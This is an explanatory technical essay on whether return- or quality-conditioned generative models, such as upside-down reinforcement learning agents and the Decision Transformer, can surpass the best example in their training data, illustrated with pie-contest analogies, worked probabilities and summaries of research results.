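# Whether quality-conditioned generative models can surpass the best examples in their training data

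## What it means to beat the best example

A quality-conditioned model takes a score, rating or quality label as input and generates output to match it. Developers train the model on scored examples of mixed quality, then request high-scoring output. Researchers have used the method to play games, propose designs and write text. Whether the output can be better than every training example depends a good deal on what "better" means.

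A generative model is a program that learns from examples how likely different outputs are, then draws new outputs with those probabilities. A language model does this one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how the model gives every token in its vocabulary a number, a formula turns the numbers into probabilities, and the software draws one token, appends it to the text and starts again. Training adjusts the model until its probabilities match what the examples contain. This is training by imitation, which rewards the model only for resembling its examples.

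In robotics and game-playing, the same idea is called imitation learning. A program is trained on what experts did in many situations and learns to do the same. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) call it a "common point of confusion" how an imitator could match or outperform its expert. They answer that imitators generally aren't designed to do so. The exceptions in their survey all add some mechanism beyond copying.

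A score can serve as such an addition. Suppose a village fair keeps the recipe of every pie entered in its contest, along with the judges' mark out of ten. A model trained on the recipes alone will write the fair's usual mixture of good and bad pies. If each recipe in the training data starts with its mark, the model learns what a 3 looks like and what an 8 looks like, and a user who types 9 gets the kind of recipe that earned nines. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019), which applied this method to agents that choose actions, relies on the fact that a poor attempt is a correct example of how to get a poor score, so the bad pies are worth keeping. It is less obvious what the model should do when the user types 10 and no pie at the fair ever got more than 9.

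### Three ways of beating the data

Say the fair has had three bakers, with three pies each.

| Baker | Marks | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 3, 4, 5 | 4 |
| Ben | 6, 6, 6 | 6 |
| Cleo | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |

The nine pies have an average score of 5. Ben is the best source, meaning the author, player or other producer of examples with the highest average score. The best example, meaning the single item in the data with the highest score, is Cleo's pie that scored 9.

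A model whose pies average 5.5 beats the average of the data, which anyone could do by leaving out the worst recipes. A model whose pies average 6.5 beats the best source's average, which *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) calls transcendence. But every pie from that model may still be worse than Cleo's 9. To beat the best example, a model has to produce a pie that deserves more than 9.

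An average above 9 would establish all three claims, while a single pie above 9 establishes only the last. A model that makes one 9.5 among a hundred pies that otherwise score 3 has beaten the best example, but its average is well below that of the data. Baking more pies also tends to raise the score of the best one. Comparing the best of a thousand outputs with the best of nine examples favors the model, so a claim about a model's best output means little without the number of outputs it was chosen from.

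Plain imitation achieves none of this. A perfect imitator of the three bakers makes pies that average 5, just like the data. That average rises only if something shifts the probabilities toward better pies.

### Conditioning on a score as reweighting

Write s for the situation (the recipe so far), a for the next choice and g for the score. The probability that a source makes choice a and ends with score g can be written in two ways:

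P(a, g | s) = P(g | s) · P(a | s, g)

P(a, g | s) = P(a | s) · P(g | s, a)

Both lines describe the same quantity. Setting them equal and dividing by P(g | s) gives

P(a | s, g) = P(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

The left side is the probability of a choice given the score, which a quality-conditioned model aims to learn. The first factor on the right is how often the sources make that choice regardless of score. The fraction compares how often the choice leads to score g with how often score g occurs overall. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) says the resulting policy "re-weights the behavior", meaning that conditioning on a score makes some choices the sources already made more frequent and others less frequent.

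At a larger fair, 30% of pies use butter and 70% use margarine. Among the butter pies, 20% earn a 9, compared with 5% of the margarine pies, so the overall rate is 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 9.5%. Asking the model for a 9 multiplies butter's share by 0.20/0.095, about 2.1, which raises it from 30% to 63%. Margarine still makes up the other 37%, because some margarine pies also earn a 9.

Conditioning favours the better choice without always taking it, and the effect can be tiny. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) describes two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, which the sources pick equally often. Conditioning on success changes those shares to 49.5% and 50.5%. The success rate rises from 50% to 50.005%, one hundredth of the gain from always taking the better option. Russo also proves that exact conditioning on success never lowers the success rate.

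The identity has two limits. If no source ever makes a choice, P(a | s) = 0, and reweighting leaves it at zero. If no source ever reaches a score, P(g | s) = 0, and the division is undefined. Brandfonbrener and colleagues therefore make their guarantees depend on return coverage, where the return is the total reward an agent collects over an episode. Coverage is how often the training data contain outcomes as good as the one asked for, so it is zero for a 10 at the village fair.

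The P in the identity can mean either frequencies among the recorded pies or the probabilities with which these bakers would produce pies if they kept baking. A score higher than any recorded pie's has a frequency of zero but can still have a positive probability, so the identity doesn't by itself rule out beating the best example.

### Absent from the sample, or impossible

A simplified pie has two parts, a crust and a filling, and each is either good or bad. A baker gets each part right with probability 0.1, independently of the other. The pie's score is the number of good parts, so it can be 0, 1 or 2.

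The probability that both parts of a pie are good is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The probability that a sample of 50 pies contains no such pie is 0.99^50, or about 0.6, so the best example has a mark of 1 in roughly six samples out of ten. But a sample of 50 contains on average five good crusts and five good fillings, and the chance that it contains no good crust is 0.9^50, or about half a percent.

Take one of the samples without a 2 and load it into a lookup table, which stores the fifty pies and returns one with the requested mark. Ask for a 2 and the table has nothing to return. Now take a model that has learned the parts separately, so that it represents which crusts add a point and which fillings do. For that model the identity does have an answer. A good crust has probability 0.1, a pie with a good crust reaches 2 with probability 0.1, and a 2 has probability 0.01 overall:

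P(good crust | mark of 2) = 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.01 = 1

The same holds for the filling. Every pie the model writes on request is a 2, compared with one in a hundred of the bakers' pies, and each of the model's pies beats the best example in the sample.

The bakers could have made that pie, though, and just hadn't yet. If the fair had recorded 500 pies, the chance of finding no 2 among them would have been 0.99^500, less than 1%, and the same model with the same recipe would almost certainly have only equalled the best example. Whether an output beats the best example therefore depends partly on the size of the sample.

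The gap widens quickly as the number of parts grows. If a pie has ten parts, each good with probability 0.1, all ten will be good in only one of every ten billion pies, so none will ever appear at a fair. Yet a sample of 50 pies has about a 95% chance of containing at least one good version of every part. For long and complicated things, nearly everything excellent that the sources could have produced may be absent from the sample.

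All this assumes that good parts stay good together, which the sample can hardly test. The best fillings might be wet, for example, and ruin the best crusts. In a village where the two never work together, a sample of 50 pies is certain to contain none that scores 2. If they are independent, the probability of such a sample is still 0.6, so fifty pies do little to tell the two villages apart. A model that learns the parts separately will write the same recipe in both.

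A pie with a fruit that no baker in the village has ever had is different because its probability is zero under the process that made the sample. No amount of further baking would produce it. The same is true of a mark of 3 in the two-part contest, and learning the parts separately does not help produce either.

### Low-temperature sampling

Conditioning uses scores to shift a model's probabilities. Low-temperature sampling, another common method, shifts them without scores by favouring the model's most probable outputs. The user chooses a temperature T, and the software raises each option's probability to the power 1/T, then divides by the total so that the results add up to one.

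Suppose the next word of a recipe is "sugar" with probability 50%, "honey" with 30% and "syrup" with 20%. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so the squared probabilities are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. These add up to 0.38, so the probability of "sugar" rises to 0.25/0.38, or about 66%.

| Temperature | sugar | honey | syrup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.5% | 32.2% | 26.3% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
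| 0.1 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.01% |

A temperature of 1 leaves the learned probabilities alone. Towards 0 the most probable option takes everything.

This calculation does not take quality into account. A low temperature removes the minority's mistakes at a step where most bakers choose well, but it also removes the exceptions to a bad habit that most of them share.

Language models apply the temperature token by token, which is not the same as favouring the most probable whole output. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, describe equating the two as a common misconception. Suppose 40% of pie recipes are apple with cinnamon, 30% berry with lemon and 30% berry with mint. The model chooses the fruit first, and berry leads apple by 60% to 40%. At a temperature near 0, the model almost always writes a berry recipe, even though apple with cinnamon is the single most common one.

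### Four routes past the data

Filtering makes a model produce more often what the best part of the data already shows. In the simplest version, a developer sorts the examples by score and trains only on the top fraction. Of the nine pies from Ada, Ben and Cleo, the four with marks of 6 or more average 6.75, so a model that imitates only those four beats Ben, the best source, on average, but it can't score higher than the best pie, Cleo's 9.

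A model that denoises beats its sources by dropping the errors they do not share. If each baker gets a different step of a recipe wrong, the most common version of every step is the right one, and low-temperature sampling will tend to find it. When the recipe is so long that every baker makes a mistake somewhere, the resulting recipe can beat even the best example.

Recombination joins good parts of different examples into a whole that no example contains, such as the crust from one and the filling from another. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, this is usually called stitching. *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it as combining segments of different trajectories (an agent's recorded runs) into trajectories that the dataset did not contain.

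In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use slightly different categories: denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. In skill selection, the model answers each question as the source who knows that subject would, which is close to filtering by subject. In skill generalization, it combines facts spread across different sources, which is a kind of recombination. They note that their framework leaves out "skill discovery".

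A model extrapolates when it extends a learned relation between score and output past the highest score in the data. Suppose pies with 100, 150 and 200 grams of butter scored 5, 6 and 7. A model that has learned this trend may respond to a request for a 10 with a recipe that uses 350 grams. The 10 is only the score the user requested, and someone would have to bake the pie to find out whether it is any good. Researchers therefore use an external scorer, which is a program, simulator or experiment that measures the quality of new outputs independently of the model.

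## Upside-down reinforcement learning, where agents are told to beat their own record

A reinforcement learning agent plays a game or controls a robot and receives rewards for what it does, so the game or the robot's task serves as the external scorer. Standard methods learn to predict how much reward each action will bring, or adjust the agent's behaviour directly to raise the total. In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed making the desired reward an input instead. A user tells the agent how much reward to collect and in how much time, and the agent uses its past experience to choose actions that fit the command.

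Such an agent starts from random play and can end up playing well, but most of the improvement depends on the new data it keeps adding as it trains. Its progress is therefore not a clear case of a model surpassing its data.

### Commands and the behaviour function

Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned the proposal into a working algorithm. Their command consists of two numbers: the desired return, which is the reward the agent should still collect, and the desired horizon, which is the number of steps it has to do so. A behaviour function takes the current state and the command and gives a probability for each action. When there are only a few states, counting is enough to work it out:

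B(a | s, r, h) = N(a, s, r, h) / N(s, r, h)

The denominator is the number of stretches of past play that began in state s, lasted h steps and had a return of r. The numerator is how many of those began with action a. The ratio estimates P(a | s, g) from the previous section by counting, with the command in place of the score.

The paper illustrates this with a game of four states. From s0, action a1 leads to s1 and gives a reward of 2, while action a2 leads to s2 and gives a reward of 1. From s1, action a3 leads to s3 and gives a reward of −1. The game ends at s2 or s3. The complete behaviour function fits in a small table.

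| State | Desired return | Desired horizon | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | 2 | 1 | a1 |
| s0 | 1 | 1 | a2 |
| s0 | 1 | 2 | a1 |
| s1 | −1 | 1 | a3 |

Suppose the agent is in s0 and the command is a return of 1 in two steps. The third row gives a1, which earns 2. The agent subtracts this reward from the desired return and one step from the horizon, so the new command is a return of −1 in one step. It is now in s1, where the last row gives a3, which earns −1 and brings the total to the requested 1.

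The table has no row for a command that asks for a return of 3, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. Srivastava and colleagues therefore train a neural network to approximate the table, hoping it will also give sensible answers for commands missing from the table. In their example, an agent that has hit a ball a few times and seen how fast it went should be able to work out that a higher speed takes a harder hit.

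Training examples are made by relabeling past episodes with the reward the agent actually collected. If the command was for a reward of 200 and the agent collected 40, the episode becomes a correct example of how to collect 40. Any stretch of play can be relabeled this way, and Schmidhuber calculates that a single run of 1,000 steps yields about half a million examples. Srivastava and colleagues used only stretches that ran to the end of an episode. They also found that networks often learned to ignore the command when it was just another input alongside the state, so they let the command multiply the network's internal signals or set some of its weights.

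### The rising target

The behaviour function only follows commands. To get high returns, Srivastava and colleagues put it in a loop:

1. The agent plays some episodes at random.
2. A memory keeps the best Z episodes so far, and the network trains on them.
3. The algorithm takes the highest-scoring episodes in memory and computes the mean M and standard deviation S of their returns.
4. It draws new desired returns uniformly between M and M + S, and sets the horizon to the average length of those episodes.
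5. The agent plays with these commands, the new episodes go into the memory, and the loop returns to step 2.

For LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the tuned version started with 50 random episodes. Each round, it added 20 new episodes, kept up to 600 of the best so far, and computed M from the top 100.

These targets can fall below the agent's record. If the top five returns are 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140, then M is 120 and S is about 14, so the commands range from 120 to 134 while the record is 140. But the agent's returns vary, and one attempt might reach 145. That episode would replace the 100 in the top five, and the next commands would range from 129 to about 142. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, the tuned version used only the single best episode. One return has no spread, so the command was always to match the record, and any improvement had to come from variation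 in the agent's behavior.

Schmidhuber had suggested much bolder commands, such as twice the highest reward ever achieved. A loop can improve without them, as the ten-part pie from the previous section shows. If each part is good with probability 0.1, about 70 of the first 1,000 pies will have three or more good parts, and the best will most likely have five. A model that learns the parts separately from those 70 gets each part right about 32% of the time, and about 64 of its 1,000 pies have six or more good parts. A second model trained on those 64 gets each part right about 63% of the time. Since 0.63^10 is about 1%, roughly ten of its 1,000 pies are perfect.

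So 3,000 pies were enough to find one the original bakers would produce once in ten billion tries. Each model only imitated the better pies already in its data, which is filtering, and no one had to request a score that the current data lacked. The drawback is that someone had to bake and taste every pie.

### How well the agents played

Srivastava and colleagues compared their agents with established reinforcement learning methods on four tasks, with 20 runs of each method.

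| Task | Score that counts as solved | Upside-down agents |
|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 200 | Solved it; similar to DQN, behind A2C |
| TakeCover (dodging fireballs) | 750 | Well ahead of DQN and A2C |
| Swimmer | 360 | Ahead of TRPO and PPO, level with DDPG |
| InvertedDoublePendulum (balancing) | 9,100 | Most runs reached the maximum of about 9,300, but slowly; some failed |

They then withheld all rewards until the last step of each episode. The established methods became unstable, slowed down or failed, apart from one version of A2C on LunarLander. The upside-down agents kept much of their performance and improved on the balancing task.

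With no human examples, these agents started from random play and finished far above it. They compare less well with all the data they had collected by the end. In evaluation, they are told to achieve only M, the average return of the top episodes in memory, so an agent that followed the command perfectly would fall short of its own best example. Each new record did beat everything the network had trained on up to then, but it was the best of many attempts, so the earlier caution about picking one output from many applies.

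Another test was whether trained agents still followed commands for different returns. For one LunarLander agent, the correlation between desired and obtained returns was about 0.98, although most of its later training used episodes near the maximum. An agent trained on the delayed-reward version scored over 200 for almost any command, while another that differed only in its random seed followed its commands. In TakeCover, commands for higher returns widened the spread of returns without raising the average.

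*Reward-Conditioned Policies*, published the same month as Schmidhuber's report, describes nearly the same loop. One variant conditions on the return, and the other on the advantage, meaning how much better an action turns out than the average from that state. The advantage variant did better on every task. It reached 238 on LunarLander, while *Reward-Conditioned Policies* reports around 150 for the first upside-down agents, whose revised version later passed 200. At evaluation, the target is the mean of the target distribution plus one standard deviation. Kumar and colleagues concede that finding better episodes depends on "generalization and random chance". When they removed the loop and trained on a fixed set of mediocre play, the return-conditioned variant did about as well as plain imitation.

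### Asking again or retraining

*Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling* (Kang, Shin and colleagues, October 2026) directly tested how much the loop contributes. The researchers trained robots on successful human demonstrations, sorted into four equal groups by a measured quality such as speed or smoothness, and always asked the robots for top-group behavior. After each round, they added the robots' successful attempts to the data, sorted everything into four groups again and retrained from scratch, so the standard for the top group rose.

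On a simulated task called Square, the first model averaged 193.7 steps when asked for the fastest group and 308.1 when asked for the slowest. After five rounds of new data, the model averaged 120.3 steps when asked for the fastest group.

Two models were given 1,800 attempts each to test whether more attempts alone could produce the same gains. One stayed frozen after training on the demonstrations, while the other was retrained between batches of 300 attempts. None of the frozen model's successful attempts was as smooth as the median success in the retrained model's final batch. This is good evidence that most of the improvement came from training on new results, since the frozen model received the same top-quality request every time.

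Conditioning still started the process. Kang and colleagues observe that attempts made under the top label can exceed the best demonstration. They attribute this to random variation and to recombination, in which the model joins the best segments of several runs. It can do this because every segment of a good run carries the good label.

The method also worked on real robots. When people remotely controlled an arm to pick cans off a conveyor belt, it moved at an average of 173.5 mm per second, compared with 257.6 under the final model. In a harder task, carrying wine glasses on a tray, people succeeded in 50 of 382 attempts (13%), and the final model succeeded in 42%. The model did better than the human demonstrations on average, but these figures don't show whether it surpassed the best one.

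*Upside Down Reinforcement Learning with Policy Generators* (Di Ventura, Ashley and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that turns a command into the weights of a second network, which then plays the game. Random noise added to those weights provides variation. On the Hopper task, where a one-legged robot hops, the average final return of 2,070 matched that of a more complicated method. The paper also reports policies that achieve returns not seen in training, though such returns could fall between those seen in training rather than above them all. *Efficient Multitask Learning in Small Language Models Through Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) used the approach to train a small language model to write prompts, and the model came within 5% of much larger models on relevance.

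### The limits of repetition

Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, show that under mild conditions, an idealised version of this loop converges to the best behaviour that uses only actions the first policy took with nonzero probability. They assume a single fixed reward and exact probabilities, as if each round had unlimited data. In practice, a possible action can be too rare to appear in the data, which is why Schmidhuber recommends changing some actions at random.

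Convergence can be slow. When each choice has a fixed success rate, k rounds multiply its original probability by that rate to the power k, before rescaling. For the two options from the previous section that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, the agent needs about 230 rounds to pick the better one 99% of the time. Russo explains the small steps with an identity in which the relative gain from switching to the conditioned choices at each state equals the variance of the available actions' success rates divided by the square of their mean. The gain is therefore small when the actions have similar success rates.

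The loop can also make an optimal agent worse when outcomes depend on chance. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. The agent chooses once between two actions, each of which leads to its own place 60% of the time and to the other action's place 40%. Half the commands name the first place and half the second. The optimal agent always takes the action that matches the command, and succeeds 60% of the time.

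This agent does worse after it is retrained on its own episodes, each relabelled with the place where it ended. Of the episodes that ended at the first place, 60% began with the first action. The other 40% began with the second action, when the agent had been told to go elsewhere, and reached the first place by chance. The retrained agent copies these proportions and takes the matching action only 60% of the time, so its success rate falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. More rounds of retraining and more data don't change this rate. Brun and Sun's guarantee allows for chance but doesn't cover this case, because their agent always pursues the same goal and never relabels a failure at one goal as a success at another.

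The problem disappears if every action has a certain outcome, because no result is then due to luck. In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) prove that the method converges to optimal behaviour in this case and that, for some classes of problem, it stays close to optimal when randomness is slight. The proofs cover small, finite problems with unlimited data. The games in the 2019 experiments involved chance, but Srivastava and colleagues suggest that it did little harm because the agent sees its new state and an updated command at every step, so it can recover from bad luck.

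## The Decision Transformer and scores above the data's maximum

Upside-down agents improve mostly because they keep playing and learn from the new episodes. In 2021, Lili Chen, Kevin Lu and colleagues applied the same idea to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded episodes. Their agent, the Decision Transformer, is a cleaner test of whether a model can surpass its data, because new data can't explain a score above that of the best recorded episode.

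The agent can sometimes join pieces of different episodes into something new, but there is much less evidence that it can achieve a return above the data's maximum when asked for one.

### From recorded episodes to a prompt

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, reads a sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. Chen and colleagues turned each recorded episode into such a sequence, with three tokens for every step: the return-to-go, the state and the action. The return-to-go is the total reward from that step to the end of the episode.

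Take an episode of three steps with rewards of 1, 0 and 2. The total is 3, so the first return-to-go is 3. After the first reward 2 remains, and after the second, which is 0, there is still 2 to come. The sequence is therefore:

3, state 1, action 1, 2, state 2, action 2, 2, state 3, action 3

Training then works like this:

1. The software computes the return-to-go at every step of every recorded episode.
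2. Separate input layers turn returns, states and actions into vectors of the same length, so that the transformer can process them together.
3. The network reads a stretch of recent steps (20 in the robot tasks) and predicts each action from everything that came before it.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the network to bring its predictions closer to the recorded actions.

As with the upside-down agents, nothing in this procedure rewards a high return.

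The user of the trained agent chooses a target return for the whole episode, and the software subtracts each reward from it, as with the upside-down agents. Those agents received only the current state, while the Decision Transformer also receives the recent history.

### Shortest paths from random walks

Chen and colleagues first illustrated the idea with a network of 20 nodes joined by one-way links. The agent has to reach a goal node and loses a point for each step it spends elsewhere, so the shortest path has the highest return. The training data consisted of 1,000 random walks of 10 steps each.

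After training, the model generated paths that were close to the shortest possible. Many of them were stretches of recorded walks. If a walker wanders for six steps and then reaches the goal in three more, the last three steps are a three-step path to the goal, and their return-to-go labels mark them as one. But 15.8% of the generated paths did not occur in any training walk. The model made these by recombining segments of different walks.

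Nobody gave the model a target in this experiment. It predicted returns as well as actions, and Chen and colleagues multiplied its probability for each path length k by a weight that favours short paths:

weight = (11 − k)^10

A path of three steps gets a weight of 8^10 and a path of six steps gets 5^10, so the weights favour the shorter path by a factor of about 110. But if the model assigns zero probability to a length from its current node, no weight can raise it. The model generated a new request at each step, and these requests were ambitious but limited to lengths it predicted were possible.

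The 15.8% measures how often the model recombined, not how often it beat the best example, since a path that no walker took can be exactly as long as one in the data. The experiment does show that a return-conditioned model can find good routes that are missing from its data, at least when the world is small and the walkers have tried almost every link.

### Requests for five times the best score

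For a harder test, Chen and colleagues used four Atari video games. They trained the model on 1% of the experience that DQN, a standard reinforcement learning method, gathered while learning each game. They reported scores on a scale where random play is 0 and a professional gamer is 100. They set the target at roughly the best return in the dataset for Breakout and Pong, and at about five times the best return for Qbert and Seaquest.

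| Game | Target relative to the data's best | Decision Transformer | Imitating all episodes | Imitating the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | about 1× | 267.5 | 138.9 | 28.5 |
| Pong | about 1× | 106.1 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
| Qbert | about 5× | 15.4 | 17.3 | 6.6 |
| Seaquest | about 5× | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

The agent did best in the two games with ordinary targets. In the other two, it scored about the same as a model that imitated every episode and received no target. Conservative Q-learning, which estimates the value of individual actions, reached 104.2 on Qbert from the same recordings, so they contained enough information to play far better.

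Chen and colleagues compared the returns they requested with the returns their agent achieved and found a strong correlation in every task. In Seaquest, they could request more than the best return in the data, which they took as a sign that the agent can sometimes extrapolate. But a high request shows extrapolation only if the achieved return also exceeds the best in the data.

A score of 2.5 is not enough to settle this either way. If the recorded play was very poor, an agent could beat all of it and still play far worse than a professional. The Seaquest target was 1,450, which implies a best recorded return of about 290. The agent averaged 1,129 game points, which, taken at face value, is almost four times the best example.

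The units probably don't match, though. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022) uses recordings from the same collection and notes that the stored rewards only range from −1 to 1. Destroying an enemy in Seaquest earns at least 20 points in the game but counts as 1 in the recordings, so a recorded return of 290 would mean at least about 5,800 game points. In that case the best recorded episode scored about five times the agent's average and well above the supposedly extreme target of 1,450. If the 290 were instead in game points, no recorded episode would have got past about 14 enemies, a strangely weak result for data that include a trained DQN agent. Seaquest is therefore poor evidence for extrapolation.

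The last column of the table shows the simplest form of filtering, in which a model imitates only the top 10% of episodes. This model did about as well as the Decision Transformer on simulated robot tasks with plenty of data, but much worse on Atari, where data were scarce. *Decision Transformer: Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* suggests that the Decision Transformer gets more out of a small dataset because it learns from every episode, including those unlike the one it is asked for.

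Brandfonbrener and colleagues reached a similar conclusion mathematically. Their guarantees for imitating the best episodes and for conditioning on return are nearly identical, except that imitating the top 1% of 1,000 episodes leaves ten to learn from, while conditioning uses all 1,000. Poor episodes help an agent get closer to the best play in the data, but this doesn't mean they help it exceed that play.

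### One agent for 41 games

Lee and colleagues trained a single model on 41 Atari games, using 100 million recorded steps from each. The recordings ran from the beginning of DQN's training to the end and so covered everything from beginner to expert play. Instead of choosing 41 targets by hand, they let the model propose its own returns, much as in the graph experiment. At each step the model gives a probability to every return R between −20 and 100, and the software multiplies it by a weight:

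weight = exp(10 · (R + 20) / 120)

Suppose the model expects a return of 20 with probability 60%, 60 with probability 30% and 90 with probability 10%. Weighting changes these probabilities to about 1.4%, 19.5% and 79.1%. A return of 100, which the model gave zero probability, stays at zero. Lee and colleagues describe the resulting targets as "high-but-plausible". Requesting five times the maximum is impossible on this scale because the model has no token for it.

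The agent scored 126% of human level, averaged over the middle half of the games, compared with 101% for the training data. It also outscored a version without return tokens in 31 of the 41 games. Lee and colleagues then compared its three best attempts in each game with the best score in the data, and they report significant improvement "in a number of games".

This is the best evidence that a Decision Transformer can surpass its best example on a difficult task. Picking the top three attempts favours the model, but the best training score was also picked from 100 million steps, far more play than the model got. The DQN agents had played with "sticky actions", a setting in which the game sometimes ignores the player's choice and repeats the previous action. Lee and colleagues turned this off when they tested their model, which gave it another advantage. They also trained the full-size model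 only once.

The improvement needn't come from recombination, and part of it may be denoising. DQN agents make some random moves during training, and the recordings include them. Lee and colleagues sampled only from the more probable actions, which removes many of these mistakes. The version without return tokens used the same sampling and did worse in most games, so requesting high returns also helped, though they never requested a return to which the model assigned essentially no probability.

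### What the coverage theorem guarantees

Brandfonbrener and colleagues worked out when an agent of this kind is sure to do well. Let H be the number of steps in an episode, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Their theorem has three conditions:

- **Coverage:** from every starting state, the sources reach the target return with probability at least α.
- **Near-determinism:** whatever the agent does, the chance that the reward or the next state differs from the usual one is at most ε.
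- **Consistency:** the target falls by exactly the reward received.

If the target is the return that the best possible policy would collect when nothing unusual happens, then the agent's average return falls short of that policy's by at most

ε (1/α + 3) H²

For an episode of 10 steps with ε = 0.0001, the maximum return is 10. If the sources reach the target in one episode out of ten, the shortfall is at most 0.0001 × 13 × 100 = 0.13. If they reach it once in 10,000 episodes, the formula gives a bound of about 100, which exceeds the maximum return and so guarantees nothing.

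When ε is zero, the shortfall is zero, however small α is. Because the theorem assumes unlimited data, a return that the sources reach once in a billion episodes is enough in principle. But α must be positive, so the theorem does not cover returns that the sources could not have reached.

The proof also reveals what an ideal agent does in a world without chance. At each step, the agent reweights the sources' choices by how often they lead to the target, and over a whole episode most of these factors cancel. What remains, when the sources follow a single policy, is

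P(episode | target) = P(episode) / α if the episode's return equals the target, and 0 otherwise

With perfect conditioning, the agent reproduces the sources' own successful episodes in their original proportions, which amounts to filtering everything the sources might have done. As in the two-part pie example, it can still beat the best recorded episode if the sample missed the sources' best play. A real network may condition imperfectly, which could make its results better or worse.

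With a finite dataset, the error bound contains 1/α multiplied by the fourth root of 1/N, where α is the coverage and N is the size of the dataset. When α halves, keeping the same guarantee takes 16 times as much data.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example in which the penalty is very large even though nothing depends on chance. The agent first chooses one of two branches. Each branch has one rewarded action, which earns 1 point each time in the good branch and half a point in the poor one. After any other action, the agent can earn nothing more. The sources enter each branch half the time, but take the rewarded action only 10% of the time in the good branch, compared with 50% in the poor one.

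If the agent is asked for 3 points, the good branch requires three rewarded actions in a row, which the sources manage with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. The poor branch requires six, which they manage with probability 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016. Most 3-point episodes therefore come from the poor branch, and the agent chooses it about 94% of the time. Higher requests make this worse until they exceed the most the poor branch can yield, which is about H/2. Only the good branch can meet requests above that, but sources that succeed one time in ten almost never succeed that many times in a row. Collecting an example takes on the order of 10^(H/2) episodes. For H = 20 that is ten billion episodes, so the odds are the same as for the perfect ten-part pie.

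But the good action itself isn't rare. It would earn a point in about five of 100 recorded episodes. Dynamic programming methods such as Q-learning value an action by adding its immediate reward to the best value available from the next state, so they can calculate that repeating the action is worth 19 points even if the best recorded episode earned only 3. Return conditioning needs a recorded episode in which the action is repeated all the way through.

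Neural networks might avoid this by generalising from low returns to high ones, so Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested them. Their data came from a point that wandered around a plane with a drift towards the top right, and the task was to reach a goal in the middle. When the reward increased gradually towards the goal, the return-conditioned agents did well. Then the researchers surrounded the goal with a ring of negative reward. A point that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring than in the goal, so few episodes, if any, ended with a positive return, and the return-conditioned agents never learned to achieve one.

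### When joining episodes fails

Recombination takes more data when coverage is low, and under some conditions it fails even with unlimited data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show such a failure with an example that works like a pair of hiking trails.

Some hikers start at trailhead A. Half of them walk to a junction, where they all turn left, away from the summit. Other hikers start at trailhead B, reach the same junction and turn right, which takes them to the summit and earns them 1 point. No hiker from A has reached the summit, though anyone reading the records could see that they would get there by turning right at the junction.

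An agent at A that is asked for 1 point has no example to follow, because every recorded hike from A earned 0. If it is asked for 0, it walks to the junction half the time, then turns left because the request is still for 0. It could succeed if the request were raised to 1 at the junction, but the usual rule changes the request only by subtracting rewards already earned. Even raising the request wouldn't help a Decision Transformer that followed its data exactly, because its input includes the start at A, and no recorded hike from A turned right.

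Experiments by Brandfonbrener and colleagues supported this. Their data contained one set of episodes that led up from the start and another that led from the left side to the goal. A simple network given the current state but not the history joined them almost as well as dynamic programming did. The Decision Transformer, which was given the history, failed completely. When the researchers added distracting episodes that led from the start to the right, the simple network failed too. It had succeeded earlier because imitating the most common behaviour happened to take it where it needed to go, and the requested return had little effect.

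Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Free from Bellman Completeness*, turned such examples into general proofs. Their first result concerns agents that see only the current state and the return-to-go. For any method of training such an agent, there is a deterministic world, and a dataset covering every action in every state, for which the agent falls at least half a point short of the best return. The proof works because two worlds can have different rewards and still produce identical training data.

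| | First fair | Second fair |
|---|---|---|
| Parts worth a point | oat crust, apple filling | butter crust, apple filling |
| Recorded pies | butter and apple; oat and plum | butter and plum; oat and apple |
| Mark of each recorded pie | 1 | 1 |
| Best possible pie | oat and apple, 2 points | butter and apple, 2 points |

The agent learns from choices labelled with the points still to come. At both fairs, the butter and oat crusts are each labelled 1, the apple filling 1 and the plum filling 0. The agent can't tell from these labels which crust earned a point of its own. When asked for 2, it must choose its crust in the same way at both fairs, so at one of them it will be wrong at least half the time.

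A Decision Transformer receives a series of returns-to-go and can recover each reward from the difference between consecutive ones, so this argument doesn't apply to it. Zhou and colleagues give a second proof, which assumes that a Decision Transformer responds to an unfamiliar request by mixing the choices in its training data. Suppose two recorded episodes have the same return but different first steps, and only one of those steps leads to the best result. A request for a higher return will then sometimes produce the wrong first step, so the average return must be below the optimum, though the proof doesn't establish by how much.

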